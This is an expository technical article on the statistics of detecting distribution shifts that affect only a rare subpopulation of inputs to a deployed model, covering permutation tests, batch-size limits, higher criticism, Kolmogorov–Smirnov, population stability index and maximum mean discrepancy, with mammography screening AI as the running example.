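# Detecting distribution shifts that affect only a rare subpopulation of inputs

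## Shifts that touch only a few inputs, and how two-sample tests look for them

Distribution shift is a change in the data that reach a machine-learning model after its developers have tested it. A model that did well on last year's data may do badly on this year's because hospitals have bought new scanners or customers have changed their habits. The correct answers often arrive months late or never, so operators commonly monitor the inputs instead. They compare recent inputs with older ones known to be normal, and a two-sample test raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. This works best when a change affects every input, and much less well when it affects only one in a hundred.

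Breast screening is a realistic example. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data from 498 X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models in use, each with two to seven software versions. They also describe an earlier study in which a software upgrade on the X-ray machines changed the images in a way the human eye could hardly see, after which an AI reader began recalling several times as many women for further examination.

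Suppose such an upgrade reaches five of the 498 machines, about 1% of them, and someone checks the AI's recall rate on 1,000 women at a time. About ten of those women have altered images. If the AI normally recalls 5% of women and now recalls 15% of these ten, the expected number of recalls per thousand rises from 50 to 51. Chance alone moves that count by about seven in either direction. The overall recall rate therefore looks normal, even though women at the five affected clinics face three times the usual risk of an unnecessary recall.

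Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on past images from 115,973 women, of whom 4,692 (4%) had been imaged on a newer machine model. The AI recalled 10.9% of these women, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Different women attended the two kinds of machine, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. If the AI had recalled women imaged on the newer machine at the older machine's rate, the overall recall rate of 6.5% would have been only about 0.2 percentage points lower. When Kelly and colleagues then ran the system live at two screening services, the mix of women varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to spot.

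### What a two-sample test does

The reference sample consists of inputs the operator knows to be normal, and the batch consists of recent inputs. Each contains n inputs unless stated otherwise. The reference sample is drawn from a distribution P, which describes how often different inputs occur in the long run, and the batch is drawn from a distribution Q. A two-sample test uses the two sets of data to decide whether P and Q could be the same. The null hypothesis is that they are the same.

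Such a test can go wrong in two ways: it can report a shift when there is none, or miss one that is there. The probability of the first error is the false-alarm rate, which the operator chooses in advance, usually 5%. Power is the probability that the test reports a shift when there is one. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) uses power as its yardstick for the surveillance that manufacturers of medical devices must carry out after a product goes on sale. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%, so a test with power near 5% is little better than random alarms.

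Images have too many pixels to compare directly with much success, so a common first step is to reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) got their best results in *Failing Loudly* by using the output scores of the model being monitored. They acknowledge that any such reduction gives many different inputs the same numbers, so this step can in principle hide a shift.

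In the simplest case, each image has one score and each set has four images. Suppose the reference scores are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4, and the batch scores are 12, 14, 16 and 18, with a mean of 15. The gap between the means is 11, and a permutation test checks whether chance alone would often produce a gap that large. If the null hypothesis is true, any of the eight scores could just as well have landed in the other set. The test therefore pools the scores, splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and computes the gap for each split. Only two splits give a gap of 11 or more: the original one and the same one with the groups swapped. The p-value is the share of splits that match or beat the original gap, here 2/70, or about 0.03. That is below 0.05, so the test raises an alarm.

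Now suppose the change affects only one of the four images in the batch. It raises the last score by ten, so the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 18 instead of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Batch scores | What changed | Gap between means | Deals with at least that gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | nothing | 1 | 48 of 70 | 0.69 |
| 2, 4, 6, 18 | one score, up by 10 | 3.5 | 40 of 70 | 0.57 |
| 12, 14, 16, 18 | all four scores, up by 10 | 11 | 2 of 70 | 0.03 |

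One changed image barely moves the p-value, even if the change is extreme. Replacing 18 with 1,800 still gives a p-value of 0.57. Every random split puts the outlier in one group or the other, where it shifts that group's mean, so a huge gap between the groups is no longer unusual. Four images are very few, and larger batches do raise the test's power.

The permutation test limits false alarms whatever statistic one computes from the two samples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, the p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. The choice of statistic affects only the test's power to detect a real shift. The difference in means is suitable when one expects averages to move. Otherwise, they suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is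 the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below the threshold.

Nobody tries every deal at realistic sizes, since two sets of 100 inputs already allow about 9 × 10⁵⁸ of them. A program draws M random shuffles instead, counts those that match or beat the real gap, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (1 + M).

The added ones look like a fudge, but without them the p-value could come out as exactly zero and the guarantee would fail.

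In monitoring, the shuffling has to reflect how the data arose. A mammography exam usually contains four images of the same woman, and breaking up such groups inflates the false-alarm rate, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole exams in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. The null hypothesis also has to be that the distributions are identical. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) shows that the false-alarm rate is exact in that case, but that the argument does not hold for a weaker hypothesis, such as equal means.

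A real but harmless difference also counts as a shift. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and detected a shift where one would expect none. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The detection was correct, although the difference did not hurt the model's performance.

### The difference shrinks with the affected share

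A simple model describes a change that touches only a few inputs. Let π be the share of inputs that belong to the affected subpopulation, R the distribution of inputs from the unaffected majority, A the distribution of the subpopulation's inputs before the change, and B their distribution afterwards. Then

P = (1 − π)R + πA

Q = (1 − π)R + πB

Q − P = π(B − A)

In the first line, the next input comes from R with probability 1 − π and from A with probability π. The second line replaces A with B. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the majority term and leaves the change inside the subpopulation, multiplied by its share π.

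In the example of the five upgraded machines, B gives a 15% chance of recall, A gives 5%, and π is 0.01, so the overall chance of recall changes by 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percentage points. Even if the upgrade had made the images unrecognisable, so that A and B had nothing in common, the overall probability of any event could change by at most one percentage point. The unaffected 99% of inputs add their full random variation to both samples but nothing to the underlying difference, so tests need much larger batches as π falls.

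R, A and B describe only inputs. So if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, P equals Q and no test on inputs alone can detect the change, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans by altering the outcomes but not the applicants' data, and the readings of all four input-based monitors stayed exactly the same.

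### Within-group, prevalence and new-group shifts

The upgrade on five machines is a within-group shift. The same women attend the same clinics in the same numbers, but their images change from A to B.

In a prevalence shift the inputs of each group stay as they were and the groups' shares change. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give the example of a model that its developers evaluate on tissue images from several hospitals and that ends up working mostly in a few of them. If the subpopulation's share goes from π to π′, the difference between the distributions is

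Q − P = (π′ − π)(A − R).

The relevant measure here is the change in the group's share of inputs, in percentage points. When a group doubles from 1% to 2% of inputs, only one input in a hundred has changed.

A new-group shift adds a small share of inputs of a kind missing from the reference sample, for instance when a clinic installs a new type of scanner. The model covers this case when A = R. The reference distribution is then R, and the difference is π(B − R).

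The same event can count as a different type of shift depending on the reference sample. Kelly and colleagues set their AI's recall threshold on data from 2016 and ran their live trial in 2023, and they list the arrival of the newer mammography machine among the causes of drift between the two. Its arrival is a new-group shift if the reference sample has no images from that machine, but if the machine already supplied 4% of the sample, buying more such machines causes a prevalence shift.

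Papers use these terms inconsistently. "Subgroup shift" and "subpopulation shift" mostly mean a prevalence shift, and both papers by Koch and colleagues introduce the term that way. A test said to "detect subgroup shifts" may therefore not detect a change inside a group whose share stays the same. "Prevalence shift" also varies in meaning. Roschewitz and colleagues, like many medical researchers, use it only for a change in how common the disease is. They call a change in the proportion of women, or of images from one scanner, a "covariate shift", the general term for a change in the inputs.

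An operator who knew which group each input belonged to could count the inputs in each group or test each group separately, but often nobody has recorded the group. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* that mammogram files carry a good deal of information about the machine and its software, but that clinics only sometimes record details such as the presence of a breast implant, and manufacturers keep other details in private fields.

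### One odd input or an odd batch

When only a few inputs have changed, one option is outlier detection, which tests whether a single input could plausibly have come from the reference distribution. Rabanser and colleagues note that their own problem, detecting shift in a batch, reduces to outlier detection when the batch contains one example. They also note that a test on a whole batch cannot identify which of its members are abnormal.

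The two can give opposite results on the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an outlier test in which the p-value of a new number is the share of all the numbers, itself included, that are at least as large. The score of 18, which had so little effect in the table, would be the largest of five when added to the four reference scores, so its p-value would be 0.2. With 99 ordinary reference scores, its p-value would be 0.01, so this test can easily flag a single value if it is extreme.

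In a prevalence shift, no single input is extreme. Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with ODIN, an outlier detector that relies on how confident a classifier is about each image. They set its threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images. When they trained a classifier on every handwritten digit except five and then showed it fives, ODIN flagged 80% of them. They then trained a classifier on all ten digits and again showed it only fives, an extreme prevalence shift, since fives make up only about a tenth of the normal data. ODIN flagged 4%, slightly less than the rate for ordinary digits. Each five was a normal digit and only the proportion of fives was unusual, so counting the digits would have revealed the shift.

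A shift within a group may or may not produce inputs that look unusual individually. An upgrade that garbles the images produces outliers, but one that sharpens them imperceptibly may produce images that each look normal. Rabanser and colleagues found shifts hard to detect when only 10% of the inputs had changed, and suggested that outlier detection might suit that setting better. That seems right only when the changed inputs look odd individually.

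Even where outlier detection works, a shift that affects only a small share of inputs is hard to detect. If ten of 1,000 inputs belong to a new group, a detector as good as ODIN was on the unfamiliar fives would flag eight of them, along with about fifty of the 990 ordinary inputs. About 50 flags are normal, and chance moves that count by about seven, so deciding whether 58 is too many requires another two-sample test, this time on flags instead of scores.

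## The smallest batch that any test could manage with

A batch that contains none of the affected inputs provides no evidence that they have changed. If each input belongs to the affected subpopulation with probability π, independently of the rest, a batch of n inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. When π is 1% and n is 100, this probability is about 37%.

To bring this below 5%, n has to be about 3/π, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The exact minimums are 29 inputs for a share of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

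The same probability limits the power of every test, whatever statistic it uses. A batch without affected inputs looks the same whether or not the shift has happened, so any alarms on such batches already count towards the false-alarm rate. Power is therefore at most the chance that the batch contains an affected input plus the false-alarm rate. If 1% of inputs are affected, the batch has 100 inputs and the false-alarm rate is 5%, power is at most 63% + 5% = 68%, even if the shift turns every affected image black. The argument also holds for a prevalence shift, with the change in the group's share in place of π.

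A batch of 3/π inputs is enough only if a single affected input is sufficient evidence of a shift. One black image is sufficient if the operator knows that normal images are never entirely black, but it is weaker evidence if the operator knows only that the reference sample contains none. If black images were rare but normal, a single one would land in the batch rather than in the equally large reference sample half of the time. Four would all land in the batch about one time in 16, and five one time in 32, so it takes five to bring the probability below 5%. The batch has a 95% chance of containing at least five only once n reaches about 9/π, or roughly 900 inputs for a share of 1%.

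### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Most affected inputs are harder to recognise than a black image, and the limit then depends on how much P and Q differ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The probability that a test raises an alarm is its false-alarm rate if the batch comes from P and its power if the batch comes from Q. The probability of any event, including an alarm, can differ between the two cases by at most TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ), the total variation distance between the distributions of whole batches of n inputs. Power minus the false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed this distance, so 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.75. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection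 For Sparse Mixtures*, also show the converse, that there is always a test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to exactly 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ).

That test requires exact knowledge of both P and Q, which nobody monitoring a model has. A real two-sample test has only a finite reference sample and no description of the shift, so it needs at least as large a batch and usually a larger one.

The distance between whole batches is awkward to calculate directly. Hellinger distance makes it manageable. For single inputs its square is

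H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x and becomes an integral for continuous data. It lies between 0 and 2. Multiplying out the square gives H² = 2 − 2ω, where ω = Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) measures the overlap of the two distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. The probabilities of independent inputs multiply, so their overlaps multiply too, and two batches of n inputs have an overlap of ωⁿ. An overlap of 0.9999 per input sounds hopeless, but over 10,000 inputs it falls to 0.37.

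Cai and Wu's inequalities between the two distances then bound the batch size. In terms of the overlap ω, the total variation distance between batches is at least 1 − ωⁿ and at most √(1 − ω²ⁿ). For that distance to reach 0.75, ωⁿ must be at most 0.66, which for small H² means that n × H² must be at least about 0.8. When n × H² reaches 6, ωⁿ is below 0.05 and the best test makes each kind of error less than 5% of the time. The smallest workable batch is therefore between about 0.8/H² and 6/H² for any P and Q.

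The smallest batch grows only logarithmically as the error rates get stricter. If both errors must stay below δ, the batch has to be of order log(1/δ)/H², as Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) note in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. They contribute a formula for unequal error rates, where an estimate based on the Hellinger distance H alone can be off by a logarithmic factor.

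### Why some shifts need 1/π inputs and others 1/π²

Suppose a new group's inputs lie entirely outside the range of the reference distribution, as the black images do. Q then gives the old inputs a total probability of 1 − π, so the overlap is √(1 − π) and H² is very nearly π. Therefore n must be of order 1/π, which matches the count at the start. Pensia and colleagues give the same example with two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with probability ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε tosses.

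Partial separation also helps. If only a fraction κ of the new group's inputs fall outside the range, those inputs make up a share πκ of the batch. Cai and Wu show that detection becomes certain as n grows if the expected number of such inputs, nπκ, also grows without limit.

A within-group shift can also get by with n of order 1/π, if the subpopulation occupies a region of its own where no majority inputs fall. The majority's terms are then the same in P and Q and cancel, which leaves

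H²(P, Q) = Σ (√(πA(x)) − √(πB(x)))² = π × H²(A, B).

A and B may overlap a good deal with each other here, but neither overlaps with R, so someone who knows the region can throw away the rest of the batch and compare the remaining nπ or so inputs with A.

The upgraded X-ray machines show how much such a region can reduce the batch size a test needs. If the records contain each woman's machine and the AI's recall decision, about 50 women from the upgraded machines are enough to detect the rise in their recall rate from 5% to 15% with 80% power. Because these women make up 1% of the total, the batch must contain about 5,000 women. If the records don't include the machine, the test has to detect a rise in the overall recall rate from 5% to 5.1%, which takes about 300,000 women. Both figures assume that the normal recall rates are known exactly, and no test that uses only these records could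 do appreciably better.

The gap arises because majority inputs can fall in the same region as the affected ones. In any region where the change adds inputs, the expected addition is at most nπ, and the count varies by chance by roughly the square root of the number that normally fall there. If only the subpopulation falls there, that number is about nπ, and nπ clearly exceeds √(nπ) once the batch contains more than a handful of affected inputs. If a fixed share of the majority also falls there, the number is proportional to n, so the chance variation is proportional to √n, and nπ reaches a similar size only when n is of order 1/π².

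The Hellinger distance gives the same answer. When P and Q are close everywhere, H² is approximately

¼ Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x),

and Q − P equals π(B − A), so the numerator contains π². In a region that belongs to the subpopulation alone, P equals πA and cancels one of the two factors. Where the majority is present P is about as large as R, nothing cancels, and π² remains.

In one example of full overlap, the new group's inputs look exactly like one particular half of the normal inputs, so the shift only makes that half slightly more common. The table compares the batch size needed to detect such a group with the batch size needed to probably include at least one affected input.

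| Share π | Batch with a 95% chance of containing an affected input | Batch for 80% power if affected inputs look like half of the normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 620 |
| 1% | 299 | about 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 6.2 million |

Each time the group becomes ten times rarer, the middle column grows tenfold and the last column grows a hundredfold. At a share of 0.1%, the batch needed for 80% power contains more than 6,000 affected inputs.

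A recent result puts a limit on power in the overlapping case at any batch size. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study whether a language model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training. An unknown share π of the questions is contaminated, and the model's responses to those follow a different distribution, so the mathematics is that of a new-group shift. They prove that every test satisfies

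power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ √((1 + π²ρ²)ⁿ − 1).

Here ρ² is the chi-squared divergence of B from R, which is the average of (B(x)/R(x) − 1)² over normal inputs x. It is 0 if affected inputs have the same distribution as normal ones, and 1 in the table's example. For a share of 1% and a batch of 1,000, the limit is 21%. Such a batch contains ten affected inputs on average and almost always contains at least one, but any test will still miss the shift at least 79% of the time.

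Shihab and colleagues also point out that no guarantee can be based on π and n alone. If the affected inputs make no difference to what the operator measures, ρ is 0 and no batch is large enough. If some of them fall where normal inputs never do, ρ is infinite, so the formula gives no minimum batch size and the 1/π rule applies instead.

They also tested a planning formula for tests that average a score. For 80% power it gives n ≈ (2.49/(πe))², where e is the difference between the average scores of affected and normal inputs, measured in standard deviations of the normal inputs' scores. The estimates of e held up on new data, but the formula failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks, because the normal approximation was poor at the small sample sizes the formula prescribed. The approximation is much more reliable for the tens of thousands of inputs in the lower rows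 of the table.

### Affected inputs in the tail

Affected inputs may also overlap with the majority but lie towards its edge, where normal inputs are scarce. Sparse-mixture detection, a branch of statistics, covers how far towards the edge they must be for a test to detect them.

In the standard model, each input has a score that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the shift, a share π of the scores comes from a normal distribution with mean μ instead. Ingster tied both quantities to the batch size in 1997:

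π = n^(−β)

μ = √(2r log n)

The exponent β measures how rare the affected inputs are. At β = 1/2 their share of the batch is 1/√n, and at β = 1 the batch contains one affected input on average. The number r measures how strong the shift is. At r = 1 the affected scores average √(2 log n), which is roughly the highest score to expect among n normal ones.

Ingster and, independently, Jin found a sharp boundary between the detectable and the undetectable, which Cai and Wu state as

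r*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1.

If r is above r*(β), both error probabilities of the best test tend to zero as n grows. If r is below r*(β), the sum of the two error probabilities tends to one for every test, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

In a batch of 10,000 with 0.1% of inputs affected, β is 3/4, because 10,000^(−3/4) is 0.001, and r* is 1/4. The affected scores therefore have to average √(2 × ¼ × log 10,000), or about 2.1, standard deviations above normal for any test to detect the shift. About ten scores are affected, so they raise the batch mean by only 0.0021. The standard error of that mean is 0.01, so the change is about 0.2 standard errors, far too small to notice.

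Other batch sizes give the following figures for the same share of 0.1%.

| Batch size n | Expected affected inputs | Distance μ at the boundary, in standard deviations | Resulting move of the batch mean, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 1.1 | 0.60 |

In the table, the affected scores have to be about as extreme as the highest normal score to be detectable when n is near 1,000, or 1/π. The boundary reaches zero at n = 1,000,000, or 1/π², and for larger batches an ordinary average will eventually detect any fixed μ.

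The boundary describes what happens as n tends to infinity, so it is only a rough guide for a batch of 10,000. In the worked example, ρ² is 99, and the limit from Shihab and colleagues caps the power of any test at about 70%. Simple tests do much worse. For example, one that raises an alarm when two or more scores exceed 4 would catch the shift about 13% of the time. Detection therefore starts to be possible at roughly 2.1 standard deviations, but reliable detection in a batch of this size needs a larger distance.

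Cai and Wu extend the boundary to many non-normal distributions and to affected inputs that vary in strength. If the strengths are all multiples of √(2 log n), only the largest multiple matters, however few of the affected inputs reach it. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a software upgrade that distorts most images slightly and a few badly may be detectable from those few. But the result is for very large n, and a real batch may contain none of the badly distorted images.

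### Higher criticism

If the affected scores in the worked example move out to three standard deviations, the batch mean shifts by 0.3 standard errors, which a test on the mean detects about 9% of the time. The rule that looks for at least two scores above 4 detects the change 57% of the time. It does better because, on average, only 0.3 in 10,000 normal scores exceed 4, compared with 1.6 of the ten affected scores. The mean combines those ten scores with the random variation of 9,990 others.

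But 4 is a good threshold only for this combination of share and strength, and an operator knows neither in advance. Donoho and Jin solved this problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), with a statistic that builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It tries all thresholds and compares each count with the variation that is normal for that threshold. In symbols,

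HC = max over t of √n × |Fₙ(t) − F(t)| / √(F(t)(1 − F(t))),

where F(t) is the probability that a normal score is at most t and Fₙ(t) is the share of scores in the batch that are.

The statistic works because its denominator scales each excess by how much the count varies by chance. Suppose that 5,100 of 10,000 scores are above zero, where 5,000 are expected. Chance moves that count by about 50, so the excess of 100 is 2 standard errors. If two scores are above 4, where 0.32 are expected, the excess of 1.7 is 3 standard errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has no such denominator, so the excess of 100 in the middle outweighs the excess of 1.7 in the tail.

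Higher criticism reaches the boundary r*(β) without needing the values of π or μ. Cai and Wu prove that the same holds for a wide class of other changes to normally distributed scores.

*On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) examines a weakness of the test at realistic batch sizes. The most extreme score in a batch can be very extreme by chance, and the denominator does not properly account for this because the count in the far tail has a skewed distribution. For 100 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold has to be above 10, whereas the leading term of the asymptotic formula gives 1.74. With a threshold that high, the test can miss a deviation of 5.8 standard deviations in the middle of the distribution.

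They recommend an older statistic by Berk and Jones, which reaches the same asymptotic boundary. It sorts the scores, calculates the probability of a value that extreme at each rank, and takes the smallest of these probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, the plain sum of the scores did best when affected inputs were relatively common. Higher criticism did best when very few inputs were affected, but very strongly, with the maximum score close behind. The Berk–Jones statistic did best in between. All of these methods could fall well short of the best possible test, which uses the true share of affected inputs and the true strength of the effect.

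If normal scores follow a heavy-tailed power law, extreme values are common, and a threshold that catches the affected inputs also catches many normal ones further out. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, prove that higher criticism does not reach the detection boundary in this case. A scan statistic, which counts the scores between every pair of limits, does reach it. The affected scores form a cluster, and the scan can count them without including the normal scores beyond it.

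All of these statistics work on one number per input. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, extends the boundary to inputs of any kind, including images, and warns that reducing each input to one number may lose the information that makes the shift detectable. One version of higher criticism avoids ad hoc reductions by using each input's likelihood ratio. It doesn't require knowing how many inputs are affected, but it does require knowing what affected inputs look like, which few operators will know before they notice the change.

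### When the reference distribution is unknown

The original higher criticism requires F, the exact distribution of normal scores, but an operator has only a reference sample. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapt it to two samples. They sort the inputs of each sample into the same large set of categories and compare the counts in each category. If a category is equally common in both distributions, each of its inputs is as likely to come from one sample as from the other, so they can compute a p-value for the category as they would for tosses of a fair coin. Higher criticism then checks whether there are too many small p-values. One application is public health surveillance, where each outbreak raises the counts of a few clinical features and nobody knows in advance which.

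When the categories have high counts, the boundary for r is exactly twice the one for a known reference. Since μ grows with the square root of r, a deviation has to be about 1.4 times as large to be detectable. This is because the reference count is as noisy as the batch count, and the difference between them contains the noise from both. Donoho and Kipnis show that this penalty disappears if the reference sample is much larger than the batch, which is easy to arrange when normal inputs from past months are plentiful.

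Not knowing the reference distribution hurts detection more when counts are low. The method then cannot detect some rare differences from two samples, although every rare difference in the model would be detectable in the limit if the reference were known.

Unlike the β above, theirs describes how few of the categories change, which is different from how rare the affected inputs are. An upgrade on five machines may spread its 1% of inputs over many categories or concentrate them in one, so the boundary does not translate directly into a batch size for a given π. It does show that an operator can look for a few unusual counts among thousands without knowing beforehand where they are.

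Other versions replace the known reference with a weaker assumption. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, assume only that normal scores are symmetric around zero, which might hold for the difference between two measurements of the same patient. They order the scores by absolute size and check whether positive signs are too common among the largest. This test reaches the boundary for normally distributed scores. The classical tests that they examined, including the t-test and the signed-rank test, fall far short of it when π is below 1/√n.

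An operator with many parallel data streams, such as one for each X-ray machine, can compare the streams with each other. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (2020) calibrates higher criticism by permutation, which doesn't require knowing the distribution of normal data. It reports almost no loss of power in simulations compared with a test given that distribution. Permutation is not valid in every setting, and *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (2023) develops a rank-based version that applies more widely.

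The limits in this section also assume independent inputs. Images from the same mammography exam are not independent, and if they are nearly interchangeable, n should be the number of women, not images. Shihab and colleagues treat their benchmark questions the same way, counting near-duplicates and repeated answers to the same question only once.

The usual alarm threshold for higher criticism also assumes independence. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, derives the distribution of higher criticism for large sets of test statistics when neighbouring ones depend on each other and the dependence fades with distance. For normally distributed statistics, the resulting test still reaches the optimal boundary. Qiu also covers t-statistics from data that need not be normal, but only by leaving out the more lenient significance levels, which slightly reduces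 power against moderately rare signals. Some earlier work left out the strictest levels, which greatly reduces power against the rarest signals.

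## How many inputs the standard tests need

The limits so far apply to the best possible test for a particular shift. Most operators run one of a few general-purpose tests, which need n of order 1/π² even for some shifts that the best test could detect with n of order 1/π.

The batch sizes below assume independent inputs, two samples of equal size, two-sided tests and a 5% false-alarm rate. They also use large-sample approximations, so they are accurate to two significant digits at best.

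### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at one score per input, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two samples' curves of F(t), the share of scores at or below t. In the underlying distributions, marked by subscripts, the unaffected majority cancels as before:

F_Q(t) − F_P(t) = π × (F_B(t) − F_A(t)).

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the true gap between the curves is at most π.

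For a false-alarm rate α, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds about √(ln(2/α)/n), which is 1.92/√n when α is 5%. A gap of π reaches that threshold when n is about 3.7/π². The test therefore needs about 370 inputs for a share of 10%, 37,000 for 1% and 3.7 million for 0.1%.

These figures are for complete displacement, where every affected score was below some point before the change and is above it afterwards. The power at that batch size depends on where the scores start and end up, and so does the n needed for 80% power, which ranges from about 2/π² to about 6/π². Detecting milder changes takes much more data. If the affected scores are normally distributed and rise by one standard deviation, F_A and F_B are never more than 0.38 apart, and when 1% of inputs are affected, the test needs about 250,000 inputs instead of 37,000.

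More extreme changes aren't easier for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect, because the test uses only which side of the threshold t a score is on. For example, if an upgrade turns 1% of the images black, about 900 inputs are enough for a test that counts black images, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on brightness needs around 40 times as many.

Operators usually have more than one score per input. In several set-ups, Rabanser and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers and ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each. With 32 tests at 5%, false alarms would be frequent, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so requires p < 0.0016 from each. Putting 0.05/32 into the threshold formula roughly doubles the required batch size, from 3.7/π² to 7.2/π².

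The required number of inputs grows slowly with the number of tests, which enters only through a logarithm. A monitor that runs one test a day for 30 days, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for 32 features over those 30 days, or 960 tests, raises the requirement to 10.6/π² inputs, less than three times the number for a single test. The requirement depends far more on the share π than on the number of tests.

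Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and concluded that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes detection somewhat less sensitive. The correction did reduce sensitivity, but the detailed results for batches of 50 to 500 show the same number of false alarms with and without it. This is because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test hardly ever raised a false alarm in these simulations, even without the correction.

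### The population stability index

Singh also tested the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the reference sample and the batch in bin i. The usual rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2, whatever the batch size.

In small batches, chance variation alone can exceed that threshold. With ten bins and a large reference sample, it contributes about 9/n on average for a batch of n inputs, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. Singh got false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, 1.6 false alarms in 30 days with batches of 200, and none with batches of 300 or more.

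With large batches, the index can instead miss real shifts. Suppose that each bin holds a tenth of the reference inputs and that a subpopulation with a share of 1% moves from one bin to another. The two bins change from 10% each to 9% and 11%, which gives an index of 0.002, a hundredth of the threshold. This kind of move produces the highest index possible for a subpopulation with share π, and that index reaches 0.2 only once π reaches about 8%. For smaller shares, the index will miss the shift in any batch large enough to avoid false alarms.

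### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, introduced a test that compares whole inputs instead of one score at a time. It starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel determines a class of smooth functions, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the averages of any one of these functions under P and under Q. Its square has a convenient form:

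MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent inputs from P, and y and y′ are independent inputs from Q. The first two terms measure similarity within each distribution and the third measures similarity between them. With suitable kernels, MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical, so with enough data the test detects any difference.

The effect of a small share follows from the definition. For any function f in the class, the average under Q minus the average under P equals π times the average under B minus the average under A. This includes the function with the largest difference, so

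MMD(P, Q) = π × MMD(A, B).

For kernels with values between 0 and 1, Gretton and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold of

√(2/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α whatever the distribution. At 5% this is 4.9/√n. MMD(A, B) is at most √2, which it reaches when all inputs in A are identical, all inputs in B are identical, and A and B have nothing in common. Setting π√2 equal to the threshold gives n of about 12/π², or 1,200 inputs at a share of 10%, 120,000 at 1% and 12 million at 0.1%.

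A permutation test usually sets a lower threshold than one that must work for every distribution. When all inputs fall into two equally common categories, for example, the lower threshold reduces the required batch size about sixfold. But both thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the batch size n grows. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest distance their most sensitive version of the test can detect shrinks at the same rate, so a group half as common still needs a batch four times as large.

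Real subpopulations also vary internally, which makes MMD(A, B) much smaller than √2. Suppose two affected inputs have an average similarity of 0.4 if both come from before the change or both from after it, and 0.3 if one comes from before and the other from after. Then MMD(A, B)² is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 instead of 2, and the batch has to be ten times as large.

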